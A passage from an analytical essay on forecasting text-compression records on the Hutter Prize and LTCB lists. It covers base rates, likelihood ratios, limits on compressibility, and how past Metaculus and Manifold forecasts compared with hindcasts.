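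The LTCB is a harder test of the trend-only model. In Mahoney's table of 25 March 2026, nncp v3.2 was still first. Records from cmix v2 to nncp v3.2 had reduced the total by an average of 0.8% each. At that rate, reaching 89.35 MB would have taken 24 more records, or about 13 years. Less than eight months later, the table of 19 November listed a total of that size, according to Tom's Hardware.

Even if each new record had matched the largest step on the list up to then, 1.86%, ten records would still have been needed, and at the record rate the chance of ten within that time was about one in two million. Adding a jump term of 0.04 a year would have raised the forecast to 2.6%, which is still low. A common way to score forecasts uses the formula for the length of a code, giving a penalty of −log₂(p) bits when an event forecast with probability p happens. The penalty is 21 bits for the trend-only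 forecast and 5 bits for the one with a jump term.

A forecaster should restart the calculation from every new award. By 30 October 2026, any new prize record had to be below 100 million bytes, so the next record would cross that threshold. The estimates in the previous section put the chance of a new record within a year at 43 to 49%.

A new distant threshold, say 90,000,000 bytes, replaces the old one. Its distance from fx2-cmix-T is 0.1096, about the same as the old distance, but the set of past steps now includes the 7.46% jump. The six other enwik9 steps average 0.0121, which puts the threshold nine records away. Including the jump raises the average to 0.0214 and lowers the estimate to five records. Resampling all seven steps gives a 54% chance that five records are enough, mainly because one draw in seven is another jump of the same size.

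A forecaster can reasonably leave the jump among the ordinary steps or account for it with a separate rate j, but doing both counts the same event twice.

### Crossing on one list and not the other

"enwik9 compressed below 100 million bytes" had different answers on the two lists in the autumn of 2026. cmix-neif 2.0 was far below that size on the LTCB by 19 November, while the prize record of 30 October was still 0.42% above it. Such gaps have often lasted for years:

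| Threshold (bytes) | First below it on the LTCB | First below it on the prize list | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 million | cmix v18, Aug 2019 | starlit, May 2021 | 1.8 years |
| 114 million | nncp v2.1, Feb 2021 | fx-cmix, Feb 2024 | 3.0 years |
| 112 million | nncp v3, Apr 2021 | fx2-cmix, Sep 2024 | 3.4 years |
| 110 million | nncp v3.1, Jun 2021 | cmix-lex, Jun 2026 | 5.1 years |
| 108 million | nncp v3.2, Oct 2023 | fx2-cmix-T, Jul 2026 | 2.8 years |

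After 2026, it would be unsafe to add about three years to any crossing on the LTCB, as the gaps might suggest doing. Four of the five LTCB dates belong to nncp, which needed a graphics card and so could never have won the prize. The gap may have been close to zero between 107 and 101 million bytes, since fx2-cmix-T itself probably displaced nncp. cmix-neif also runs on an ordinary processor, although it may need too much processor time to qualify for the prize.

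A program can come close to qualifying for the prize and still miss it because it runs too slowly. In a 2021 exchange in which Mahoney reported on cmix-hp, Hutter told its author, Byron Knoll, that the program was too slow by any measure and that he should ideally halve its running time. The limit was then 50,000 hours divided by the machine's Geekbench score. On one test machine that allowed 60 hours, and starlit took 67. Hutter accepted this but said he probably would not do so again. The limit has since risen to 70,000 hours divided by the score, which gives contestants 40% more time. Organisers can therefore move a crossing date by changing the time limit, even if no one writes better code.

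The minimum step also means that an entry can cross a threshold without winning a prize. After fx2-cmix-T, for example, an entry of 99.7 million bytes would be under 100 million but too small an improvement to win. A question about a "program" under the threshold would resolve yes on that entry, while one about a "prize record" would stay open.

Whether fx2-cmix-T crosses the threshold may depend on whether its prize total or its LTCB total is used. The LTCB total for fx2-cmix is 441,463 bytes below its prize total. If the difference is the same for fx2-cmix-T, its LTCB total would be 99,983,209 bytes, just under the threshold, although its prize total is above it.

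### How low the file can go

Records can't keep shrinking by the same percentage forever, as a constant log step implies, because some program that outputs enwik9 is the shortest. Each record's total size is an upper bound on that minimum, but the records don't show how much smaller the minimum is.

Mahoney explains why nobody can compute the minimum in general. Suppose a program could compute the length of the shortest description of any string. A small program could then use it to search all strings in order and print the first whose shortest description is at least 10,000 bits long. But the small program would itself be a description of that string in fewer than 10,000 bits, which is a contradiction.

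Statistical tests can't find the minimum either. Mahoney's example is a billion zero bytes encrypted with the password "foobar". The result looks random to anyone who doesn't know the password, and no ordinary compressor could shrink it, yet a very short program could produce it. English text isn't encrypted, but the example shows that failing to compress a file further doesn't prove it is at its minimum size.

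People have therefore looked to estimates of the information in English. Shannon's guessing experiments gave only a range, 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, because different sets of probabilities could have produced the same guesses. Cover and King later had people bet on the next letter and concluded that the figure was at most 1.3. Mahoney thinks this is too high, because people overrate unlikely outcomes. He estimated about 1 bit per character by simulating Shannon's game with models whose predictions he knew.

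Converted to enwik9, these estimates are plainly not a floor:

| Estimate | Bits per character | Equivalent size of enwik9 |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon, upper end; Cover and King, upper limit | 1.3 | 162.5 million bytes |
| Mahoney, with capitals and punctuation | 1.25 | 156 million bytes |
| Mahoney, letters and spaces only | 1.0 | 125 million bytes |
| Shannon, lower end | 0.6 | 75 million bytes |

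Programs on the LTCB passed 125 million bytes in 2014. By the autumn of 2026 only Shannon's lowest figure was still below the record.

The estimates transfer poorly to enwik9 because they describe prose, while enwik9 also contains markup, which lowers the average number of bits per byte, and user IDs, which raise it. In an invented case, if prose made up 70% of the bytes at 1 bit each and markup the other 30% at 0.2 bits, the average would be 0.76 bits. A program can also use a nearly identical passage from half a billion bytes earlier, which no human guesser could do. But people guess with the help of a lifetime of reading that the estimates don't count, while every byte of knowledge stored in a contestant's program counts toward the compressed size.

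It is also uncertain how much of the progress comes from modelling English. In his lecture slides *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026) points out that winning programs often exploit XML, other regular formatting and the conventions of the English Wikipedia. He doubts that anyone knows whether the programs learn syntax and meaning or just formatting, and he suspects that recent entries fit enwik9 too closely to do as well on other files. The prize rules allow this, since a program only has to work on enwik9. If he is right, even a perfect estimate of the entropy of English would be little help in predicting how far enwik9 can be compressed.

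Results from large language models could be read as weak evidence that little is left to remove from enwik9. Tsai (2026) reports that such models, without further training, compress the file to about 18% of its size on an adjusted measure that counts the model. A website that lists the paper's results gives 8.5% on the raw measure, which leaves the model out. That is 85 million bytes, close to the 83 million for Chinchilla and not far below cmix-neif. The evidence is weak because Chinchilla did not read the whole file in order, and a model that did might do much better.

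Although nobody knows the floor, a forecaster can test whether it matters. Suppose that L bytes can never be removed, and that each record takes away a constant share of the rest. Both the distance and the steps then change to

ln((old size − L) / (new size − L))

Starting from fx2-cmix, with the four steps known in June 2026, the number of average records needed is:

| Assumed minimum (L) | To 100 million bytes | To 90 million bytes | To 80 million bytes |
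|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 16 | 25 |
| 60 million bytes | 9 | 19 | 34 |
| 75 million bytes | 9 | 23 | 52 |

A floor at Shannon's lowest figure hardly changes the forecast for 100 million bytes, so a forecaster could leave it out there, but it doubles the number of records needed to reach 80 million bytes.

A floor would show up on the prize list as longer waits between records, because the rules require each record to improve on the last by at least 1%. If the floor were 75 million bytes, each award from starlit to fx2-cmix would have removed about 4% of the bytes above it. Once the record reached 80 million, the next winner would have to remove at least 16% of the remaining excess at once. Once it fell below 75.8 million, no further prize record would be possible.

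On the LTCB the steps themselves could shrink, but shrinking gains from one program are poor evidence that the file is near its minimum size. Fabrice Bellard's last three improvements to nncp cut the total by 2.09, 1.65 and 1.32 million bytes, each about a fifth less than the one before. A constant rate of shrinkage fits these reductions almost perfectly. If they had kept shrinking at that rate forever, they would have added up to another 5.2 million bytes and ended at a floor of about 102 million. By July 2026, fx2-cmix-T was below that floor.

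## When present conditions should change the estimate

A record rate uses only the dates of past records. A forecaster usually knows more, for example that somebody has posted a smaller archive or that the organisers have raised the prize. Such news should change the estimate only as much as similar news has helped tell years with a record from years without one. Most of it has helped little, so it deserves little weight.

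The adjustment is easiest in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(news | record within 12 months) / P(news | no record within 12 months)

On 30 October 2026, the base rate for a new prize record within a year was 42%, or odds of 0.42 / 0.58 = 0.72. News that is twice as common before a year with a record as before a year without one doubles the odds to 1.45, which is a probability of 59%.

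### A qualifying program is already public

The strongest news is an entry that meets the size target. The prize's history gives a small sample for estimating its likelihood ratio. Of the 13 enwik8 submissions that the Hutter Prize page lists in full, only four won. But seven of the others were earlier versions by Alexander Rhatushnyak, who won with a later version within 189 days every time. It makes more sense to count each run of versions by one author as a single candidate, and to include only candidates at least 1% smaller than the record at the time. By this count, enwik8 had five candidates: Rhatushnyak's four winning series and Dmitry Shkarin's durilca, which used too much memory. Enwik9 had eight known candidates by the end of October 2026: the seven winners and Byron Knoll's cmix-hp. Across both files, 11 of the 13 candidates won, or 85%.

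If a candidate fails, somebody else may still set a record. Shkarin's failure in August 2006 came 40 days before Rhatushnyak's first winning entry. Allowing the ordinary 42% chance after a failure gives

0.85 + 0.15 × 0.42 = 0.91

which is odds of about 10. Dividing by the old odds of 0.72 gives a likelihood ratio of 14.

That figure is probably too high, because the organisers publish only the winners for enwik9. If there was one unlisted failure for every winner on that file, eleven of twenty candidates succeeded, and the same calculation gives a ratio of 4. A ratio of 7 is a reasonable middle value. It raises a base rate of 42% to 84%. The lower base rate of 32%, which comes from counting twelve-month windows, rises to 77%.

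Having no entry under review matters mostly for short forecasts. If there is none today, the comment period rules out an award in the next 30 days. An award within twelve months would have to go to an entry submitted in the first eleven, which lowers the chance from 42% to 39%. These limits don't apply to a question that uses the date in the prize table, which can be earlier than the review.

A program that is public but not under review is weaker evidence. For example, cmix-hp was small enough for the prize but too slow, and no one set a prize record until 757 days after Mahoney posted its size.

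The comparable program in November 2026 was cmix-neif 2.0. It may also be too slow, judging by Tom's Hardware's timings, but it can give up far more compression for speed than cmix-hp could, because its total is 10% smaller than the next prize requires, compared with 0.4% for cmix-hp. In Mahoney's March table, cmix v21 took 2.3 times as long per byte as fx2-cmix, and its total was only 1.9% smaller. It also used more than three times the memory. The machines differed and cmix-neif may behave differently, but its author could plausibly give up several percent and still win. The award at its present size would be about €55,000, which is a good reason to try. A ratio of 4 seems fair for such a program, and it raises the estimate from 42% to 74%.

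### When the other list is already ahead

An LTCB result below the prize target is not always a sign that the prize record will soon fall. In March 2026 two programs were below the target, nncp v3.2 by 2.2% and cmix v21 by 1.3%. *NNCP* dates the release of nncp v3.2 to October 2023, before fx2-cmix existed, so nncp's result was below the target the whole time fx2-cmix held the record.

From January 2021 until fx2-cmix-T arrived in July 2026, there was always some LTCB program small enough for the next prize. That period includes both the 776 days that starlit held the record and the five days that cmix-obias did. A condition that always holds is equally common before a record and before a year without one, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

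The reason a program with smaller compressed output doesn't qualify can be informative. nncp needs a graphics card, and tuning its settings wouldn't change that. A program that runs on an ordinary processor but is two or three times too slow is much closer to qualifying, because prize contestants have become good at making programs faster.

### Money and rules

The tenfold increase in prize money in February 2020 would have been a poor reason to raise the estimate. There was one record between the announcement and fast cmix in July 2023, the same number the old enwik8 rate of 0.30 a year would have produced. This isn't a clean test, since the file changed at the same time, but doubling the rate on the day of the announcement would not have improved the forecast for those years.

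Changes to the limits are easier to assess because one can check them against existing programs. If a longer time limit makes a known program eligible, that program becomes a posted candidate, and the ratio for posted candidates applies to it. If no known program becomes eligible, the change only gives contestants more room, and its effect may take years to appear.

### Counting attempts as well as years

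A record needs someone to attempt it, and a rate per year hides how often anyone does. The submissions for enwik8 show this clearly:

| Period | Submissions listed | Authors | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug–Nov 2006 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Dec 2006–May 2007 | at least 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2009 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2010–2016 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The page abbreviates the versions between paq8hp6 and paq8hp12, so there may have been up to five more in the winter of 2006–07.

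decomp8 stood for eight and a half years without a single listed challenge before the one that beat it. The long gap is therefore poor evidence about how often a serious attempt succeeds. It mainly shows that hardly anyone was making one, at least in public.

Counted per attempt, the record looks much steadier. The first award came after eight submissions and the last after one, a range of eight to one, or three to one if each author's series counts once. The waits ranged from 50 days after the contest opened to 3,087 days, or about sixty to one. So it helps to split the rate in two:

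records per year = serious attempts per year × records per attempt

Part of this steadiness comes from contestants mostly submitting what they expect to win. He did something similar for the LTCB, comparing configurations on enwik8 to choose which to run in full on enwik9. A count that included every private experiment might look quite different. Submissions also arrive at nearly the same time as the record, so they are a poor early warning. The number of people working on public copies of the last winner's code would be a better one, if somebody tracked it.

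If twice as many people make equally good and independent attempts, the rate doubles, and the twelve-month chance rises from 42% to 66%. In practice, attempts interfere with each other. Several people who find the same 1% improvement at the same time produce only one record. Under the Hutter Prize rules, the organisers handle entries in order of submission, so a total between 108,574,923 and 109,685,197 bytes was small enough for a prize before cmix-lex and too large after it. David Freelan's cmix-obias cleared the new target by only 53,053 bytes.

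The 30-fold increase in entries that Bowery reported in August 2026 allows a rough test of whether success per entry held up. Before that summer, records had come at 0.40 a year. Thirty times that rate is twelve a year, or about three in the 98 days after fx2-cmix-T, but the organisers' list of 30 October showed none. Even leaving out the last 30 days, whose entries could not have finished their review, there would be only an 11% chance of seeing no records if success per entry had not changed. A backlog of reviews or the sudden drop in the size to beat could explain the result, but it is more likely than not that the average entry's chance of winning had fallen.

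### What AI coding tools contributed

By 21 June 2026, a group called ml-intern-explorers had set up a project in which autonomous language-model agents work in parallel to compress enwik8. The agents post plans on a shared message board, claim lines of research such as variants of PAQ and cmix, run experiments and publish their results. The score counts the size of both the archive and the zipped decompressor. A result on enwik8 could not win the prize, but an idea that works on this small file may also work on the larger one the prize uses.

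The link between AI tools and the winning entries is a guess. The page for cmix-obias doesn't mention whether AI tools were used. Coding agents do well at small, testable speed improvements like the ones in that program, so their involvement would not be surprising. The argument is even weaker for cmix-lex and fx2-cmix-T, because it is based on the timing of the burst.

There is better evidence that the tools had become good enough to matter. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports on the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a contest in Tokyo with one division for open-ended optimisation. Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat OpenAI's system there in 2025, but the system won by a wide margin in July 2026. Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score.

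Improving a compressor resembles such a task because every change to the code has a measurable result, but the feedback is slower. A contestant whose program takes 50 hours on enwik9 can complete about three full runs a week on one machine. Agents can speed up the programming and run many small tests in parallel, but they can shorten a full run only by making the program faster.

Tools affect the forecast through the number and quality of attempts. A forecaster who has already raised the rate because there are more entries shouldn't raise it again because AI agents wrote some of them. Similarly, once a program is public, the forecast depends on whether it qualifies, and knowing which tools produced it adds almost no information.

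### Cheaper computing

Faster processors hardly help a prize entry directly, because the time limit is halved on a machine with twice the benchmark score. Bowery says the prize is restricted to general-purpose processors to guard against what the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls the hardware lottery, in which the ideas that look promising depend on the machines that already exist.

Cheaper computing can still help with development by letting contestants try more variants at once or train a small component in advance, as Freelan did. These gains build up gradually and are already part of the trend, so an ordinary year of falling prices should get a likelihood ratio of about 1.

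Software speed is the more useful sign. In the Hutter Prize's questions and answers, Marcus Hutter noted that large Transformers had reached the best results by learning as they compress, but were still too slow for enwik9. Speed was therefore a known obstacle, and a Transformer compressor that became several times faster on a processor would have been a reason to raise the estimate, even before it set a record.

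### Other benchmarks as reference classes

Records in artificial intelligence generally fall much faster than compression records. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks into one score per model. According to Epoch AI (2026), the lead changed 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, or more than seven times a year, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

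| Reference class | Events per year | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Prize records on both files | 0.54 | the next prize record, under average past conditions |
| Prize records on enwik9 | 1.05 | the next prize record, if recent conditions last |
| New LTCB records, 2014 to March 2026 | 1.8 | any improvement at the top of the LTCB |
| New leading programs on the LTCB, same period | 0.25 | which program will lead |
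| Lead changes on Epoch's index, 2024–2026 | 7.3 | which frontier model will lead |

The lead changes about 30 times as often among frontier models as among programs on the LTCB, partly because of who is competing. Several large companies develop models at the same time and release new ones for commercial reasons, whether or not they expect to top an index. For most of its history, the LTCB depended on a few individuals working on it on the side. The companies can also spend more on each new model, and a model's size doesn't count against it.

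The difference in scoring also matters. A model can take the lead on Epoch's index by improving slightly at any of many tasks. The index is a statistical estimate, so some leads may be smaller than its error. A prize entry must beat the record for compressing one fixed file by at least 1%, and the organisers can measure the result to the byte. A lead of seven weeks would be only slightly longer than the prize's comment period.

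At seven changes a year, the chance that a leader keeps its place for twelve months is less than one in a thousand. That rate would have made a new record almost certain within a year of September 2024 if applied to the prize, but none came. The index would be a suitable reference class for compression only if well-funded teams began releasing competing programs every few weeks and no minimum improvement were required.

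In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Simon Ott and colleagues studied a much wider set of 3,765 benchmarks for images and language. They found that many quickly approached saturation, where scores are so high that little room for improvement remains, and that others were never widely used. Progress often came in unforeseen bursts.

The study predates today's frontier models, so it is now useful as history. It supports expecting bursts and quiet periods in compression too. Its findings on saturation apply less well to compression, because a test score has a known maximum of 100%, while nobody knows how small enwik9 can be compressed. Many benchmarks are also quiet because people have moved on to a harder one. If contestants began to leave enwik9, that would be a good reason to lower its estimate as well.

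### What followed earlier bursts

Someone who has just seen several records fall is likely to make the opposite mistake and assume that the burst is the new normal rate. On 14 May 2007 the contest was 281 days old and had produced two records, or 2.6 a year. At that pace, 26 more would have followed in the next ten years, but only one did.

A forecaster in 2007 could hardly have known better, because the prize had no older history to compare with the burst. By 2024 it had one, and the whole history gave a 36% chance of another record within twelve months. But fast cmix, fx-cmix and fx2-cmix had arrived within 415 days, and the two intervals between them gave a rate of 1.76 records a year and an 83% chance. No record came for 661 days, and a wait that long had a 4% chance at the faster rate. Under the code-length penalty used above for the LTCB forecast, the forecast based on the burst was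 penalized 2.5 bits for the first year and the one based on the whole history 0.6.

A compromise is to give evidence less weight as it ages. Suppose the weight of each record and each day of waiting halves every five years. The estimate would then have been 46% in September 2024 and 58% on 30 October 2026. The five-year half-life is a judgement, but this weighting lets a burst of records raise the estimated rate without ignoring the quiet years before it.

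A burst of records should affect the forecast more when its cause is likely to last. Rhatushnyak's weekly improvements in 2006 depended on one person's effort, and the pace fell when he slowed down. The records of 2023 and 2024 were helped by public code, which remained available, but the pace still fell. The burst of 2026 had public code, a new architecture and many more entrants. These are better reasons to expect a higher rate than the earlier bursts gave, but they don't justify projecting 39 records a year from three in four weeks.

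## How past forecasts of compression records turned out

People have publicly forecast compression records at least five times since 2007. The earliest is a single sentence in a news item. Three others come from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probability distributions, and one from Manifold, a play-money prediction market.

The table compares the four platform forecasts with hindcasts, which are the forecasts the base-rate method would have given on the day each question opened, using only the records known by then. The hindcasts use the gamma formula for the record rate, draw steps at random from past steps, and leave out jumps. They have an unfair advantage because whoever chooses the reference class already knows the outcome.

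| Question | Opened | Forecasters | Crowd's median (middle half) | Hindcast (middle half) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When will enwik8 reach 1 bpc? | Jul 2017 | 91 | Mar 2024 (May 2022 to Aug 2026) | 2036 (2029 to 2048) | no confirmed self-contained program by Nov 2026 |
| Best bpc on enwik9 at the end of 2022? | Feb 2020 | 40 | 0.913 (0.895 to 0.923) | 0.903 (0.870 to 0.933) | 0.923 |
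| Will the prize record exceed a factor of 8.85 by the end of 2025? | Jul 2023 to Feb 2024 | 3 | 67% | 49% to 74% | yes, in Feb 2024 |
| Highest prize factor before 2026? | May 2024 | 6 | 9.00 (8.92 to 9.12) | 8.98 (8.88 to 9.10) | 9.03 |

### A threshold one step away

Baldrson, who had helped Matt Mahoney think through the prize criteria, reported the award for paq8hp12 on Slashdot in July 2007, when the record stood at 1.319 bpc. In that post, *Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold*, Baldrson (2007) wrote that the next winner would probably reach human performance, meaning Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bpc. The next winner, decomp8, reached 1.276 bpc, which is within that range.

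The forecast was correct, but easy to make. The record was only 1.4% above the top of the forecast range, and the two previous winners had improved it by 6.8% and 3.5%. A new winner could have missed the range only by barely exceeding the 1% minimum improvement, with a result of 1.305 bpc.

Baldrson didn't forecast a date, which would have been harder. By 10 July 2007 the contest had produced two records in 338 days. The next record, decomp8, came 683 days later. Based on the first two records, the gamma formula gives a 94% chance of another within that time.

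Crossing the threshold also meant less than the headline suggested. One commenter objected that Shannon's figure was only an estimate, and that reaching it wouldn't make a program as smart as Shannon. The program that crossed 1.3 bpc two years later, decomp8, was still a PAQ-style compressor.

### When enwik8 would reach 1 bpc

Metaculus' *Hutter prize* (2017) asked when "a compression method" would achieve 1 bit per character on a 100 MB sample of Wikipedia. The question opened on 3 July 2017 and closed to new forecasts on 15 September 2019. The median forecast from 91 forecasters was 21 March 2024. The forecasters put a quarter of their probability before 4 May 2022 and another quarter after 17 August 2026.

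The prize record on the opening day was still decomp8, at 15,949,688 bytes. The total had fallen by 1.2% a year since the March 2006 baseline. To reach the threshold of 12,500,000 bytes, the natural log of the total had to fall by another 0.244. That would take nearly 20 years at the same pace, so extending the trend gave a crossing date of 2037.

The hindcast in the table has almost the same centre. If the size of each future improvement is drawn from the three steps known at the time, reaching the threshold takes between four and eight more records. The contest had produced three in eleven years, so the median crossing date is 2036, with only an 8% chance of a crossing by the crowd's median date.

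The crowd had two more years of information before the question closed. In November 2017 phda9 cut the record by 4.2%, and by September 2019 the trend implied that the threshold would be crossed in 2034. The record would have had to fall by about 4.4% a year from then on to reach the threshold by March 2024, more than three times its historical pace.

Research on language models may explain some of this optimism. In January 2019, eight months before the question closed, Transformer-XL reached 0.99 bits per character on held-out enwik8 text. Forecasters could have taken this as a sign that compressors would soon make similar gains, although the figure was a test loss, not a compressed size.

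The trend also leaves out jumps. By July 2017, no prize record had come near the 22% reduction needed to cross the threshold in one step. If we add half a hypothetical jump of that size to the eleven years of history, the hindcast's median moves from 2036 to late 2029. This shift comes entirely from the assumed jump, but it makes the crowd's date look less far-fetched.

### Whether anyone has reached it

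The crowd's median date passed without any self-contained program getting below the threshold. In 2021 Fabrice Bellard's paper *NNCP v2* gave enwik8 results of 1.19 bpc for cmix and 1.20 for his own program. In March 2026 the best enwik8 result in Mahoney's table was still cmix's 1.170 bpc. In November 2025 Metaculus showed no result for the question, which was scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2030.

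The question's title doesn't say whether the size of the model counts. If it doesn't count, someone had crossed the threshold by February 2026, when Tacconelli reported 0.939 bpc for Nacrith, excluding its model weights. That date is between the crowd's median and upper quartile, so on this reading the forecast was reasonably good.

For self-contained programs, the answer became uncertain in the autumn of 2026. Tom's Hardware lists a cmix-neif 2.0 result only for enwik9, at 89.35 MB, but results from other programs on both files allow a rough estimate for enwik8. With cmix v21, the compressed enwik8 file is 13.5% as large as the compressed enwik9 file, and with nncp v3.2 it is 14.0% as large.

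| If cmix-neif 2.0 scales like | Estimated enwik8 file | With a decompressor of the same size as that program's |
|---|---|---|
| cmix v21 | 12.1 million bytes | 12.3 million bytes |
| nncp v3.2 | 12.4 million bytes | 13.0 million bytes |

The estimates for the compressed file alone are just under 12.5 million bytes, while those that include the decompressor range from below that threshold to above it. The true figure could be outside this range, because some techniques, such as reordering the articles, help much more on the larger file. The same scaling gives 13.6 million bytes or more for fx2-cmix-T, the prize record of 24 July 2026, so it almost certainly didn't cross the threshold.

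Few people now have a reason to try to cross the enwik8 threshold, because the prize moved to enwik9 five months after the Metaculus question closed and enwik8 results have not been eligible for prize money since. The ml-intern-explorers project still works on enwik8 and is one project that might cross it.

The crowd gave a 75% chance of a crossing by 17 August 2026, and the hindcast gave 16%. If no self-contained program had crossed by then, the code-length penalty is 2 bits for the crowd and about 0.25 bits for the hindcast. But if cmix-neif crossed in November 2026, the crowd's median date was less than three years too early and the hindcast's was nearly ten years too late. One run of cmix-neif on enwik8 could therefore change which forecast looks better.

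### The best result on enwik9 at the end of 2022

Metaculus' *Hutter Prize* (2020) collected forecasts of the best bpc on a 1 GB sample of Wikipedia at the end of 2022. It opened on 27 February 2020, six days after the larger prize was announced, and closed on 1 June. The median forecast from its 40 forecasters was 0.913, and the middle half of their distribution ran from 0.895 to 0.923.

Metaculus resolved the question at 0.923, which matches the 115,352,938 bytes achieved by starlit, the only program to win the prize in that period. The crowd's median forecast implied a 2.2% reduction from the 2019 baseline, while starlit achieved 1.1%. The outcome was just below the crowd's upper quartile, which was 0.9234 before rounding. Metaculus gave the crowd a baseline score of 72.2, on a scale where a forecast spread evenly over the allowed range scores zero.

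The hindcast did worse. It used only enwik8 data because the new contest was just six days old. Enwik8 had produced four records in 13.6 years, a rate that gives a 42% chance of no new record by the end of 2022, which would have left the figure at 0.933. The smallest improvement on enwik8 was 3.2%, so a new record with a similar improvement would have brought the figure to 0.903 or lower. The actual outcome fell between 0.903 and 0.933, a range to which the hindcast assigns no probability.

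The enwik8 steps were a poor guide because the new contest required only a 1% improvement. A forecaster who kept the old rate but expected a winner just above the new minimum would have had a median of 0.924, which was almost exactly right. That choice is much easier to make after seeing the outcome, though anyone who read the rules in 2020 could have made it.

The same 40 people expected too much progress by the prize's count but too little by the LTCB's. At the end of 2022 the LTCB's leader was nncp v3.1, at 0.869 bpc, well below the crowd's lower quartile. Extending the LTCB's own trend of 1.7% a year from February 2020 would have given 0.884, which is closer but still too high.

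### Two questions about 2025

Yuxi Liu asked on Manifold, *On December 31, 2025, will the Hutter prize record be above 8.85?* The figure is the compression factor, the original size divided by the total size, so higher is better. The record was 8.76 when Liu wrote the question, so the question dates from between July 2023 and early February 2024. Liu explained that the next winner needed a factor of at least 8.85, so the question amounted to whether anyone would win by the end of 2025.

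Liu used a base rate. There had been about one entry every two years since 2017, and the latest was from July 2023, so at that rate the next one would come before the end of 2025. But that rate depends on counting the 2019 baseline, which didn't win a prize. Without it, there were two awards in the 5.7 years after phda9, or about one every three years.

A straight line also gives a date rather than a probability. If new records occur at a constant average rate of one every two years, there is a 71% chance of at least one between mid-July 2023 and the end of 2025. The market's 67% was close, though it came from only three traders.

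The hindcast for this question depends on the opening date and the reference class:

| Reference class | If the question opened in mid-July 2023 | If it opened on 2 February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Both files | 59% | 49% |
| enwik9 only | 74% | 63% |

On 2 February 2024 fx-cmix won with a factor of 8.88. A record can't get worse, so that settled the market's question, but a mirror of the market still showed a 67% probability that November. Unless the mirror was out of date, traders had left the price unchanged for nine months.

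The other question, Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2026, what will be the highest compression factor achieved* (2024), required a numeric forecast. It opened on 9 May 2024, when the record was 8.88. yuxi_liu_wired (2024) had posted an earlier version two days before, which Metaculus annulled the day the new one opened. Its four forecasters had a median of 9.34. To reach that, the record total would have had to fall by 5% in 20 months, which would have taken four or five more winners with improvements of the usual size for enwik9.

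Six forecasters answered the new version. In June 2025 their median forecast was 9.003, with quartiles of 8.92 and 9.116. The outcome was 9.03, the Hutter Prize table's compression factor for fx2-cmix. Fraser still called that program the best solution in January 2026, and the next record, cmix-lex, is dated 26 June 2026.

The median was within 0.3% of the outcome, which is less impressive given that fx2-cmix had already won in October 2024. Eight months later, the crowd still put more than half of its probability on factors below the existing record, which were impossible. The forecasters had probably not updated since the early months of the question. By November 2025 the median had moved to 9.04, but the lower quartile, 9.01, was still below the record.

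If the June figures mostly reflect what people thought in 2024, a hindcast from May 2024 is a fair comparison. By then the enwik9 contest had produced three winners in 4.2 years. The hindcast gives a 31% chance of no further winner by the end of 2025 and the same chance of exactly one. Its median is 8.98, slightly further from the outcome than the crowd's, and its range is slightly wider. The horizon was so short and the steps so small that any reasonable method would have given a forecast close to 9.

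### Whether forecasters usually expect too little

Five compression forecasts are too few to show a general tendency, but a larger set of forecasts on AI progress has been scored. They answered questions that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned from Metaculus for a prize tournament. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clearly resolved by June 2023. For each one, he checked where the outcome fell in the crowd's forecast distribution as it stood when the question closed.

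Across all the questions he found no bias, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. Economic indicators also came in slightly lower than forecast, but by too little to rule out chance.

Of the 69 questions, 32 were about benchmarks. The outcome was better than the crowd's optimistic quartile on 15 of these and worse than its pessimistic quartile on seven. If the crowd were well calibrated, we would expect eight of each on average.

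Many of these misses happened because forecasters expected almost no change. In one question, forecasters predicted the best score in June 2021 on COCO, a test of finding objects in images. The middle half of the crowd's distribution ran only from 57.3 to 57.6. About a month after the question closed, a new paper beat the record, and the result was 58.7. On another image benchmark, the forecasts seem to have drifted towards the existing record as months passed without news, even though the trend over several years suggested another improvement was due.

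Five of the questions were about language models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is closely related to text compression. A perplexity of 16 means that the model needs an average of four bits per word, since 2⁴ is 16. The crowd's median forecast for January 2022 on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, was 15.71, and the outcome was 14.80. That is equivalent to a forecast of 3.97 bits per word and an outcome of 3.89, which is 2.2% lower. The crowd's error was somewhat larger than the average winning step on enwik9 before July 2026.

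Four of the five perplexity results were better than the crowd's optimistic quartile. For the fifth, the crowd correctly expected hardly any change over five months.

These tests put fewer limits on hardware and model size than the prize does, so they are more comparable to the LTCB. The LTCB's enwik9 result for the end of 2022 was also better than the crowd's optimistic quartile. One explanation is that forecasters follow AI research in general, and its results reach a contest without hardware limits sooner than one restricted to an ordinary processor, but one question on one list is only weak evidence for this.

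Prieto is cautious about his results, which nobody else had thoroughly checked. Most of the questions resolved before or soon after ChatGPT appeared, so they provide little evidence about forecasting at the pace of recent years. He found no bias in an earlier set of 34 AI questions, though he considered the set too small to break down by subject.

The crowd was also not very accurate in the tournament. Its average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numeric and date questions on Metaculus, and about 30% of its forecasts did no better than spreading probability evenly over the allowed range. Scores were not noticeably worse for longer horizons, and they were no better for questions with more forecasters. But every tournament question had at least 25 forecasters, so we can't infer much from this about a question with three or six.

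### How little five forecasts can prove

In three of the compression questions, forecasters had to predict a date or a size. If only a self-contained program counts as reaching 1 bit per character, progress was slower than the crowd's median forecast on two of them and slightly faster on the third. Even with an unbiased crowd, progress would be slower than the median on at least two of three questions half the time, so this result isn't evidence of bias.

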